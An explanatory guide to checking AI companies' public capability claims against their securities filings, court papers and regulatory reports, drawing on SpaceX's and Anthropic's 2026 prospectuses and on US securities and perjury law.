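# Checking AI companies' capability claims against their legal and regulatory filings

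## What is being compared, and where are the documents found?

AI companies describe their systems to the public in product launches, interviews and posts, and to investors, courts and regulators in documents that follow stricter rules. Readers can check one account against the other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, called solar-powered AI data centres in orbit "a no brainer" and predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years at the latest (*Musk at WEF*, pv magazine, 2026). In June, SpaceX warned prospective investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the same project "may not achieve commercial viability".

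Outsiders need such documents because most of the evidence about AI models comes from the companies that sell them. A developer chooses which tests to run, which version of a model to test, how many attempts to allow, and which results to publish. Independent testers can query a released model, but they seldom see its training data, records of how customers use it, the failures staff have logged, or unreleased models.

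Companies write most of their own filings, just as they write their capability claims, but outsiders decide what they must disclose in them. The SEC, the US securities regulator, sets the topics an annual report must cover, an opposing lawyer chooses the questions a witness must answer under oath, and a road safety agency decides which crashes a carmaker must report.

### Kinds of capability claim

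A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do, how well, how reliably or with how much human help. The most familiar kind concerns performance on a given task. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers.

Autonomy claims concern how much a system does without a person, and companies make them to warn of risks as well as to promote their systems. According to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed AI systems acting on their own among the risks to its investors. Reliability claims concern how often and how a system fails. For example, SpaceX told investors that the AI tools it uses internally expose it to "hallucinations" (fluent but false output) and to errors by AI agents.

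Safety claims are about harm. SpaceX warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok carry heightened risks, including nonconsensual imagery. Anthropic went much further, telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Claims about scale give the size of a model or the hardware it uses. SpaceX put the "nameplate compute draw" of its AI business at 1 gigawatt for the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.3 gigawatts a year earlier. "Nameplate" means rated capacity, which can differ from actual use. Finally, some claims are about future ability, such as Musk's forecast for orbit. A more important example is in Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop",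 meaning AI that improves its own successors.

Different kinds of claims need different evidence. Readers can check a figure in gigawatts against electricity records, and a claim about a driverless car's reliability against crash reports. They can't check a forecast for 2029 until then, though a company's spending may show how strongly its managers believe it.

One sentence can contain both a claim and puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. "No brainer" is puffery, while "cheapest within three years" is a claim with a measure and a deadline. Reports of that deadline differ. pv magazine quotes Musk as saying "two to three years, three at the latest", while Fortune (2026), in a story of February 19, has "two years, maybe three at the latest". Musk's written statement on SpaceX's website, which Fortune (2026) had quoted on February 3, gives "2 to 3 years" and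 is the safer text to cite.

### Prospectuses and annual reports

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time must file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the SEC. The company's executives and lawyers write it for investors and the SEC's staff, with help from the underwriters, the banks that will sell the shares.

The public may not see a company's registration statement until months after the SEC receives a draft. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), a company may first submit a draft for nonpublic review, provided it publicly files both the drafts and the finished statement at least 15 days before its road show, the round of presentations to large investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came on October 26,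 so for almost five months outsiders could not read a detailed account of a leading AI developer. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and Anthropic (2026) priced its shares the same day. OpenAI had also submitted a draft by June 8, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

The drafts eventually become public too, so a reader can see what a company changed. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quoted an early version of the warning about orbital data centers in April. By June, SpaceX had widened it to include "technologies that do not exist". Readers can also consult the SEC staff's comment letters on a draft and the company's replies. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the staff release these no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect,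 so Anthropic's could appear in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

The part of a prospectus most relevant to capabilities is usually the risk factors, a list of things that could harm the company or its investors. The SEC rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, calls for the "material" factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and it discourages risks that could apply to any company. (Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important.) Companies still use boilerplate, standard wording with little information about the particular company. SpaceX opens its risk factors with a notice that it mentions past events "by way of example only", and securities lawyers circulate almost the same sentence as a template.

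Length is a poor guide to substance in these filings. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Yet Mowshowitz found most of Anthropic's filing repetitious and thought that it played down the dangers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at length about risks to shareholders and very little about risks to everyone else, but a prospectus is written for shareholders, which partly explains both criticisms.

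Once listed, a company files an annual report on Form 10-K, a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters, and a Form 8-K within days of certain important events. The SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains that the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the annual and quarterly reports. Besides the risk factors, three parts of a 10-K repay a look:

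- "Business", where the company describes its products;
- "Legal Proceedings", which names the significant lawsuits and so leads to the court records;
- the exhibits, which include important contracts, though companies may black out terms that are confidential and not material.

The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of filings. Its staff review them and may ask for changes, but the covers of the SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses both state that the SEC has not judged their accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Coverage is also uneven. Private companies file no 10-K, foreign companies usually report on other forms, and a conglomerate with many businesses can cover a well-known model in a few paragraphs about one of them.

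### Court papers

The documents in a lawsuit vary widely in how useful they are for checking a company's claims. The first to be filed are the pleadings. The plaintiff makes allegations in a complaint, and the defendant must respond to each one in an answer by admitting it, denying it, or stating that the defendant does not know whether it is true. Lawyers write the pleadings and also the briefs, which contain their arguments to the judge. Neither pleadings nor briefs are evidence, although a company's admission in an answer binds it in that case, and a brief may show which description of a product the company wants a court to accept.

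Evidence comes from people with knowledge of the facts. In a declaration, a named person, often an engineer or a manager, gives the court a written statement of fact under penalty of perjury, usually drafted with a lawyer's help. In a deposition, a witness answers the other side's questions under oath before trial, while a court reporter records every word. Trial exhibits are the documents and objects that a party presents to the judge or jury. Many are emails, slides and test results that employees wrote for one another before anyone considered suing.

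Companies hand over such material because each side in a lawsuit can force the other to produce documents and answer questions during discovery. This lets an opponent see more of a developer than any journalist or academic can. The public sees far less, because parties in US federal courts do not normally file what they obtain in discovery until they use it in the case. A deposition of several hundred pages may become public only as a dozen pages that a lawyer chose to attach to a motion.

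Pleadings and briefs usually appear on the docket, the court's running list of papers in a case, soon after a party files them. Judges can issue protective orders that keep trade secrets out of public view, and they can allow a party to file a document under seal with a redacted copy for the public. For AI companies, the redactions tend to cover training data, model design and unreleased products. Redacted passages may become public later if a judge finds the reasons for secrecy insufficient or a lawyer reads them aloud at trial.

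### Safety reports, permits and test entries

Companies must file some documents to be allowed to operate. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Company staff write the reports for the agency's engineers, and the agency publishes the data in batches. Companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential business information, including the description of what happened, which is often what outsiders most want.

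In a permit application, a company states what it plans to build, how large it will be and what it will emit or interfere with, and its consultants supply the calculations. Officials read the application first, followed by neighbours and competitors, since agencies often publish it for comment before they decide. According to Fortune, SpaceX filed plans for the orbital data centres with the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, describing a network of what amounts to a million of them. Such an application is good evidence of what a company wants permission to do but weak evidence that the company can do it, and applicants have some reason to ask for more than they will need.

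Test entries are different because they are voluntary. A company submits a system, or its results, to a body that sets a common test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs developers' face recognition software on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates. In MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, companies run the tests themselves under shared rules, and rivals can inspect the entries. The organiser decides when to publish results, and companies generally keep the inner workings of their commercial systems private. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to enter, so a missing entry does not show whether its system performs badly.

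### Consultation responses, lobbying papers and reports under AI laws

When a public body asks for views on a proposed rule, companies send consultation responses, which their policy staff and lawyers write to try to change the rule. Responses are voluntary, and US agencies usually post them during or soon after the comment period, leaving out passages they accept as confidential. Lobbying papers are harder to get. US law requires lobbyists to report each quarter what they spent and on which issues, but a memo that a lobbyist gives a legislator becomes public only if someone releases or leaks it.

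The newest category is reports that legislators require from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. SpaceX lists the relevant laws among its risks: the EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Under the California law, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but they must give their reasons. Reports of serious incidents go to the state's emergency office, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. European regulators also receive more than they publish.

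### Where to look

Most of these papers are free, but they sit in separate systems that do not search one another.

| Access point | What it holds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EDGAR (the SEC's database) | Prospectuses, annual and quarterly reports, exhibits, SEC comment letters | Free; no drafts until the company files publicly |
| PACER (US federal courts) | Dockets and filed papers in federal cases | Charges by the page; no state courts, no sealed papers |
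| CourtListener (run by the nonprofit Free Law Project) | Free copies of many PACER documents | Gaps where no user has yet bought and shared a document |
| regulations.gov | Proposed federal rules and the responses to them | Some agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission, keep their own systems |
| State utility and vehicle dockets | Power contracts and demand forecasts for data centres; crash reports and permits for driverless cars | A different site in each state; prices and customer names often blacked out |
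| Freedom-of-information requests | Unpublished documents that an agency holds | Slow; agencies may withhold trade secrets |

A freedom-of-information request is the last resort, and it can produce only records that a public body already has. The federal act does not apply to companies, courts or Congress. It also exempts "trade secrets and commercial or financial information" that is privileged or confidential, and the SEC cites that exemption in its rules on draft prospectuses. State records laws vary, and a document that a federal agency withholds may be available from a county permit office.

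## Why might a filing be more truthful than an advertisement?

A company's statement about its product is informative if the company would probably have said something else if the product had been different. Much advertising fails this test, because a company will call its model powerful and reliable whether or not it is. Many filings fail it too. For example, AI developers that sell shares routinely warn investors that their models make mistakes, and they would write much the same warning for a good model as for a bad one.

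### Six properties of an informative statement

The most familiar reason is that false statements in a filing can be punished. A company that could lose money in court, or an engineer who could go to prison, has an incentive to check a statement before signing it. But penalties deter only if someone is likely to find the falsehood, so it also matters whether a hostile party tests the claims. In a deposition, a lawyer looking for mistakes may question a witness for hours, using the company's own emails. Presenters at product launches don't face that kind of questioning, although rivals and journalists may scrutinize their claims afterwards.

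A specific statement is easier to prove false. SpaceX's figure of 1 gigawatt for its AI hardware would be wrong if the rated draw had been 0.7 gigawatts, but no outcome could disprove its warning that orbital data centres might never be profitable. How much a speaker knows is separate from how honest they are. The engineer who ran a test knows more about it than the chief executive who read a summary, and a lobbyist may know only what the chief executive remembers.

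Readers rightly give weight to a statement that hurts the interests of whoever makes it, because people are less likely to make such a statement if it is false. But an admission of weakness that would be damaging in an advertisement can help a company in a filing. A developer that advertises how much its model knows may prefer, in a copyright suit, to show how little the model retains of any particular book. A company about to sell shares protects itself by listing every weakness its lawyers can identify.

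The last property is outside verification, meaning someone with no stake in a claim has checked it. Auditors examine the accounts in a prospectus, but no rule requires anyone to audit its claims about what a model can do.

Few statements have all six. A false statement in a risk factor can bring heavy penalties, but risk factors are often vague. A false statement in an engineer's email to a colleague carries almost no penalty, but the engineer knows the facts and does not expect a judge to read the email. Such emails can therefore be better evidence than anything the company wrote for the public.

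### What a company risks by misleading investors

The strictest US rule applies to the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code), buyers of the shares can sue if the document contained "an untrue statement of a material fact" or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They can sue everyone who signed it, every director, every underwriter, and any accountant, engineer or similar professional who agreed to be named as having certified part of it. An outside laboratory that let a company name it as the certifier of a safety test could face the same liability.

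In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took care, but directors and underwriters can if they prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for believing what the document said. That defence helps outside readers because it gives banks and directors, who did not build the product and have their own money at stake, a reason to ask the company for proof. Underwriters' lawyers commonly go through a draft and ask for a document supporting each factual claim.

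Under Section 11, courts judge each part of a registration statement, including the prospectus, as of the day it took effect. Anthropic's took effect on November 18, 2026, so it does not become false if a model later gains or loses an ability. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and within three years of the offering, so Anthropic could be sued until about November 2029.

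Under Section 11, buyers can recover the fall in the value of their shares, up to the offering price, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. The section therefore protects only investors' money. A company may owe no damages under it for a false statement about a danger to the public if the share price never reacts to that statement.

Section 12 covers spoken as well as written statements, so it can apply to an executive's pitch to investors at a road show. Anyone who sells a security using a prospectus or "oral communication" that contains a material falsehood must return the buyer's money with interest, unless the seller proves that reasonable care would not have revealed the falsehood.

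The broadest rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, issued under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits material falsehoods in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in private companies, whether the statement appears in a filing or elsewhere. The SEC used it against Elon Musk in 2018 over a tweet about taking Tesla private, and Musk settled. Securities law can therefore apply to a listed company's blog posts and interviews too.

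Investors may have to prove more to win a lawsuit over an announcement than over a prospectus. Under Rule 10b-5, they must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Since 1995, they have also had to set out facts that strongly suggest this knowledge or recklessness before they can obtain any discovery. An honest mistake in a launch post creates no liability under this rule, while the same mistake in a prospectus can be very expensive. This is the best legal reason to trust a factual sentence in a prospectus over the same sentence in an announcement.

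### Sworn statements, briefs, reports to agencies and advertisements

A federal statute, 28 USC 1746, lets a signed and dated declaration replace an oath before an official if it states, "under penalty of perjury", that its contents are true. Someone who wilfully declares a material thing that they do not believe faces up to five years in prison. The risk falls on the individual and not just on the employer, so an engineer has a personal reason to refuse to sign a claim they don't believe, even if the legal department would like it included.

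Perjury has a narrow definition, however. An encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University describes the case that settled it, *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was bankrupt, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. Asked whether he had ever had one, Bronston replied that his company had held an account in Zurich for six months. That was true, but he had also held a personal account for five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because his answer was literally true, even if he had meant to mislead. The Court reasoned that the questioner has the burden of getting a direct answer from the witness. *Perjury Cases*, a U.S. Department of Justice manual for federal prosecutors, applies the ruling to evasive answers in general.

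Readers of depositions should check whether each response answers the question asked. Declarations deserve even more suspicion on this point, because nobody asks a follow-up question unless the other side later deposes the witness. An engineer can truthfully swear that "the production model does not output full articles in ordinary use" without saying what a determined user could extract or what an earlier version did.

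Briefs carry much lighter penalties. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs one certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidentiary support or probably will have after further investigation. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the paper, and judges may impose only the sanctions needed to deter a repetition. A lawyer can satisfy the rule with some evidence for a claim, even if the evidence against it is stronger.

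The false-statements statute, 18 USC 1001, makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully tell the federal government something materially false, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. It applies even to statements not made under oath, including a crash report to the road safety agency or an application to launch satellites. It does not cover what a party to a lawsuit, or that party's lawyer, submits to the judge in the case, because Congress did not want to discourage vigorous advocacy. One odd result is that a company lawyer who knowingly lies about a model in a letter to a regulator may be committing a crime, while the same lie in a brief exposes the lawyer mainly to sanctions under Rule 11 or the judge's own powers, and to professional discipline.

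Advertising also has legal limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they publish it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing the claim, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have those tests. This rule is stricter than Section 11 in one respect, because an advertiser that makes a claim without evidence breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

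Enforcement of the rule is weak. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, although competitors can sue for false advertising under a different one, and for a first offence the agency often obtains only an order to stop. (A later section covers the agency's AI cases.) The rule is still useful to researchers, because a company that advertises a precise accuracy figure to US consumers ought to have evidence for it on file, and researchers can reasonably expect the company to produce the test when asked.

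### What companies can say at little legal risk

The oldest exception to the rule against false advertising is puffery, which is praise too vague to be a statement of fact. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in Pizza Hut's suit against Papa John's that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself. The court thought the slogan became misleading beside advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought. AI companies could make the same argument about much of their vocabulary, such as "most intelligent" or "industry-leading safety". But such a phrase can become a factual claim in context, for instance if it appears above a chart of test scores.

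A company can also present a claim as an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

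Its example about televisions applies easily to AI. If a chief executive says the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, but a rival launched a sharper one last month, the executive has made a false statement of fact, even without knowing about the rival's television. If the executive had begun with "I believe", the statement would be true, provided the executive did believe it.

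The Court still let investors sue over an opinion if the speaker did not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads by leaving out facts about its basis. An executive might sincerely believe the company's televisions are best "because we use a patented technology", but the statement is actionable if there is no such patent. Omissions can mislead because investors may fairly assume that a company looked into a question before giving an opinion on it. If a developer wrote that it believed its model was safe for use in hospitals but had never tested it there, the sentence might well be misleading. But a company need not disclose every fact that points the other way. One of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a heightened legal risk, and the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether omissions of that kind made the opinions misleading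 in context. When "we believe" precedes a capability claim, a reader learns what the managers thought, and can look in the rest of the sentence for facts that could be false.

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts. In private lawsuits, it protects a listed company's forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as such and attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Several appeals courts treat either condition as sufficient, so good enough warnings can protect even a forecast the speaker did not believe.

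Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour for predictions, which helps to explain why prospectuses contain fewer predictions than interviews do. A company selling shares for the first time can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine, under which specific warnings beside a forecast may keep it from being misleading. The safe harbour also did not cover Musk's three-year deadline for cheap computing in orbit, because SpaceX was a private company when he gave it. The prospectus later included a warning that the project might fail, which is what a lawyer would add if investors were likely to have heard the prediction.

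Companies can often omit information without legal risk too, at least outside a prospectus. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) involved a company that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41%. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that SEC regulations required companies to disclose such known trends.

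The justices ruled unanimously that a "pure omission" does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue. Investors must show that the missing fact made something the company did say a half-truth. Section 11, however, expressly covers facts that a registration statement should have included, and the SEC can still punish a company that breaks its disclosure rules. An AI company's silence about a problem is therefore stronger evidence that the problem doesn't exist in the case of a prospectus than in the case of an annual report. In either document, silence is weak evidence if no rule required the company to mention the problem.

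Disclosure requirements may shrink. *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that the SEC proposed in May to let large newly listed companies avoid some of its most demanding disclosure rules for up to five years. The threat of a lawsuit may also weaken. In a 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that in September 2025 the commission stopped blocking offerings by companies that force shareholders into arbitration. Delaware has banned mandatory arbitration clauses for federal securities claims, and Atkins asked what Texas would do. Arbitration is private, so where companies adopt it, outsiders would also lose the kind of court papers that have revealed the most about other industries.

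Companies have the most freedom to mislead when they try to influence policy. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and in 1961 the Supreme Court refused to hold a group of railroads liable under competition law for a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers, because the campaign's purpose was to obtain legislation. The Court has since said that it tolerates less misrepresentation in courts and other bodies that decide individual cases. The false-statements statute still applies to a consultation response sent to a federal agency, but much of what companies write in these responses is prediction or opinion, which is hard to prove false. The statute covers submissions to Congress only in administrative matters and formal investigations, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary lobbying memo to a senator's office.

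### Too many warnings, and very careful denials

Liability makes companies careful, but not necessarily informative. A company is legally safer if it has warned of a danger that later comes about, and adding another warning does it almost no harm. Eric Juergens, a corporate lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton, compared risk factors to "a free insurance policy" in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). He explained that investors who bought after the warning cannot sue and say they did not know.

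Atkins supported the 2005 rule that brought risk factors into annual reports, and remembers that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now among the longest in annual reports. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten it by requiring a summary from any company whose risk factors ran past fifteen pages, but many companies kept the long version and added the summary. A report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California, cited by Bloomberg Government, found that the section averaged nearly 14 pages among S&P 500 companies in 2024, up from just over 12 in 2020. Corporate Compliance Insights expects companies to keep writing long sections even after further reform, because they use detailed risk factors as a defence in fraud suits.

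Investors and companies disagree about the remedy. The US Chamber of Commerce wants protection from lawsuits over events that would affect most companies. The New York City Comptroller's Office answered that "liability drives reliability". Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil wealth, said that when many companies share a risk, the valuable information is how exposed a particular company is and what it plans to do. Readers of AI filings can therefore skip a sentence about hallucinations in general, but one that names the product, the customers affected and the cost deserves attention.

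Briefs distort in the opposite direction. A lawyer defends the narrowest proposition that will win, because a broader one gives the opponent more to attack. A developer fighting a claim about one novel will argue that the plaintiff has not shown copying of that novel, and will avoid any general statement about what its model stores. Readers who summarise this argument as "the company denies that its model memorises books" attribute to the company a statement it did not make.

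Court rules also allow a party to argue in the alternative. A company may contend that its advertisement was true, that if it was false it was puffery, and that if it was not puffery nobody relied on it. The puffery argument is a legal position, not an admission about the product, though a headline could easily present it as an admission that the company's claims were meaningless. A court can stop a party that has won on one position from taking the opposite one in a later case, but a party that lost or settled is usually free to change its position.

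### Warnings about things that have already happened

A warning can be deceptive if it presents something as a possibility when it has already happened. One federal judge compared this to telling a hiking companion to watch for a ditch when the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

Alphabet and Facebook both faced legal action over filings that described a known problem as something that might happen. In 2018 Google, which Alphabet owns, discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private user data. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which described data leaks as a possibility, had not materially changed. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Facebook similarly warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could misuse its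 users' data, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019, and the Ninth Circuit allowed the shareholders' case to go ahead in 2023.

Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it without a decision, so the law still varies by region. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands that risk factors are about the future and that investors are unlikely to infer from them that nothing has gone wrong yet. Bloomberg Government reported that Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, has asked the SEC to write a similar view into its rules. If the SEC agreed, readers would learn even less about the past from the word "could" in a risk factor than they do now.

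Lawyers have since adapted. SpaceX begins its risk factors with a notice that it mentions past events only as examples, which looks like a response to these rulings. The notice discourages readers from assuming that a risk without an example has never materialised. That caution is justified, because "may" is compatible with an event that has already happened. A change from "may" to "has" between two drafts, or between one year's report and the next, is much better evidence that something occurred, because a company has little reason to make that change otherwise.

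### How much should a warning change a reader's mind?

Two cautionary sentences can differ widely as evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 companies each sell one AI product, and that 200 of the products have a certain serious defect. Before reading anything, a researcher would give each product a 20% chance of having the defect. Every company files a prospectus. Some include a general warning that the product may have defects, and some make a specific admission, such as that the defect caused a named customer to cancel a contract.

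| Statement in the filing | Companies with the defect (200) | Companies without it (800) | Chance of the defect, given the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 180 (90%) | 640 (80%) | 180 of 820, about 22% |
| Specific admission | 60 (30%) | 8 (1%) | 60 of 68, about 88% |

The general warning barely changes the estimate because 80% of companies without the defect give it, compared with 90% of companies with the defect. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which companies with the defect make a statement divided by the rate at which companies without it do. This ratio is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125, for the warning, and 30 divided by 1, or 30, for the admission. To update an estimate, a reader multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by the admission's ratio of 30 gives odds of 7.5 to 1, or about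 88%.

The second column of percentages matters most. An admission is strong evidence because penalties, hostile questioning and a company's interest in selling all make false ones rare. If 5% of the sound companies made the admission instead of 1%, perhaps because their lawyers were overcautious or readers misunderstood the wording, 40 of them would join the 60 defective ones, and the chance that a company making the admission was defective would drop to 60%. A researcher who cannot estimate how often a sound company would write the same sentence does not yet know how much weight to give it. The easiest way to find out is to read the same section in a dozen competitors' filings.

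Omissions from a filing can also be evidence. In this example, 20 of the 180 companies that leave out the general warning have the defect (11%), so the absence of the warning is more informative than its presence. A missing admission is less informative than a missing warning, because 140 of the 932 companies that make no admission have the defect (15%).

A researcher can multiply the ratios for two statements only if the statements are independent, meaning that each would still vary with the facts if the other did not exist. A company that repeats an admission in its prospectus, its annual report and a declaration may have copied all three from one engineer's memo. If so, the researcher should count them as one piece of evidence.

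## What do prospectuses and annual reports reveal?

Two companies that train leading AI models sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026, SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. Both had to describe their AI businesses to buyers who could sue over a false statement, and both described the risks at length. A few of those warnings are useful for studying what the models can do, but many others would look much the same in a rival's prospectus.

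### Data centres in orbit

The widest gap between SpaceX's public statements and its prospectus concerns its plan to run AI in space.

| When (2026) | Where | What Musk or SpaceX stated |
|---|---|---|
| January | World Economic Forum, Davos | Orbit is a "no brainer" and will be the cheapest place for AI within three years at the latest |
| January 30 | Application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | SpaceX wants to launch up to one million satellites |
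| February | Remarks after the merger with xAI | Space is "obviously the only way to scale" AI |
| April | Draft prospectus | The work is at an early stage, uses unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable |
| June | Amended prospectus | Some of the technologies do not exist |

The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* treats the April warning as a contradiction of what Musk said at Davos, but the two statements differ more in confidence than in content. Musk forecast the cost, while SpaceX warned that the project might fail. That warning would be true whether the chance of failure was 5% or 95%, and a company that fully expected to succeed would probably have included it too.

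The April sentence also covers more than data centres. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, quotes SpaceX as describing orbital computing together with "in-orbit, lunar, and interplanetary industrialization". SpaceX's later statement that some of the technologies do not exist may refer to factories on the Moon.

The most useful words in the warning are "in early stages", because they describe the present. They would be false if SpaceX had a working orbital data centre, and they make Musk's deadline of January 2029 look ambitious. SpaceX also told investors that it depends heavily on Starship, its new reusable rocket. Outsiders can track Starship's progress because it flies in public. If it isn't routinely carrying heavy cargo to orbit by 2028, Musk will probably miss his deadline.

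SpaceX's licence application, also a filing, has a very different tone from its draft prospectus, which it submitted only two months later. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the satellites as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. Readers need to know which agency a document was for, because companies gain from sounding ambitious when they apply for a licence and careful when they sell shares.

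SpaceWar's *The S-1* (2026) argues that the prospectus refutes SpaceX's case for investing, because the company is really a satellite internet business with a "cash-burning AI division". The accounts can show how much cash the division burns, but the risk factors cannot refute the investment case, because SpaceX would have written them whether or not that case was sound.

At Davos, Musk said that electricity was becoming the main limit on AI and that the industry might soon make more chips than it could switch on. SpaceX nevertheless warned investors about its own supply of chips. Both statements can be true, because one company may run short even when the industry as a whole has enough chips.

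### Grok's modes, the lawsuits and xAI's departing staff

SpaceX's warning about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes is more informative than its warning about hallucinations, because it names particular features and few other developers could give the same warning. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California had already opened investigations in January 2026, after users had Grok produce sexualized images of real people. SpaceX's reference to "heightened risks" could lead a reader to think such problems were still in the future.

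The company also reported a litigation reserve of roughly $530 million. Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. A reserve reduces reported profit, so managers have little reason to exaggerate it, and it is better evidence of trouble than even a long discussion of possible claims. But it is not an admission that the allegations are true, and the total does not show how much of it concerns Grok.

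Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC about what SpaceX had left out. SOC wrote that many staff had left xAI around the time SpaceX acquired it, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. It argued that these departures should have prompted SpaceX to analyse whether xAI's assets had lost value.

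Staff losses matter for capability claims because a developer may need particular people to build its next model. Outsiders can partly check who has left, for example from researchers' own announcements. SOC did not show that xAI's assets had lost value, and it is not neutral. It had already cautioned investors about buying SpaceX stock, and it owned none itself.

### What the SEC's staff asked SpaceX

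The SEC released its correspondence with SpaceX on July 13, 2026, 31 days after the shares began trading. According to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026), SpaceX submitted its draft on March 30, and SEC staff sent their first letter on April 24. Three more rounds of comments followed.

The first letter contained 56 comments. In a sample of 50 recent offerings collected by the accounting firm Deloitte, the average was 22 and the highest was 45. Large and complicated companies tend to get long letters, so the number is not a measure of the staff's suspicion. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase received 55 comments in 2020, the Chinese retailer Alibaba received 86 in 2014, and Aramark, which runs canteens, received 84 in 2013.

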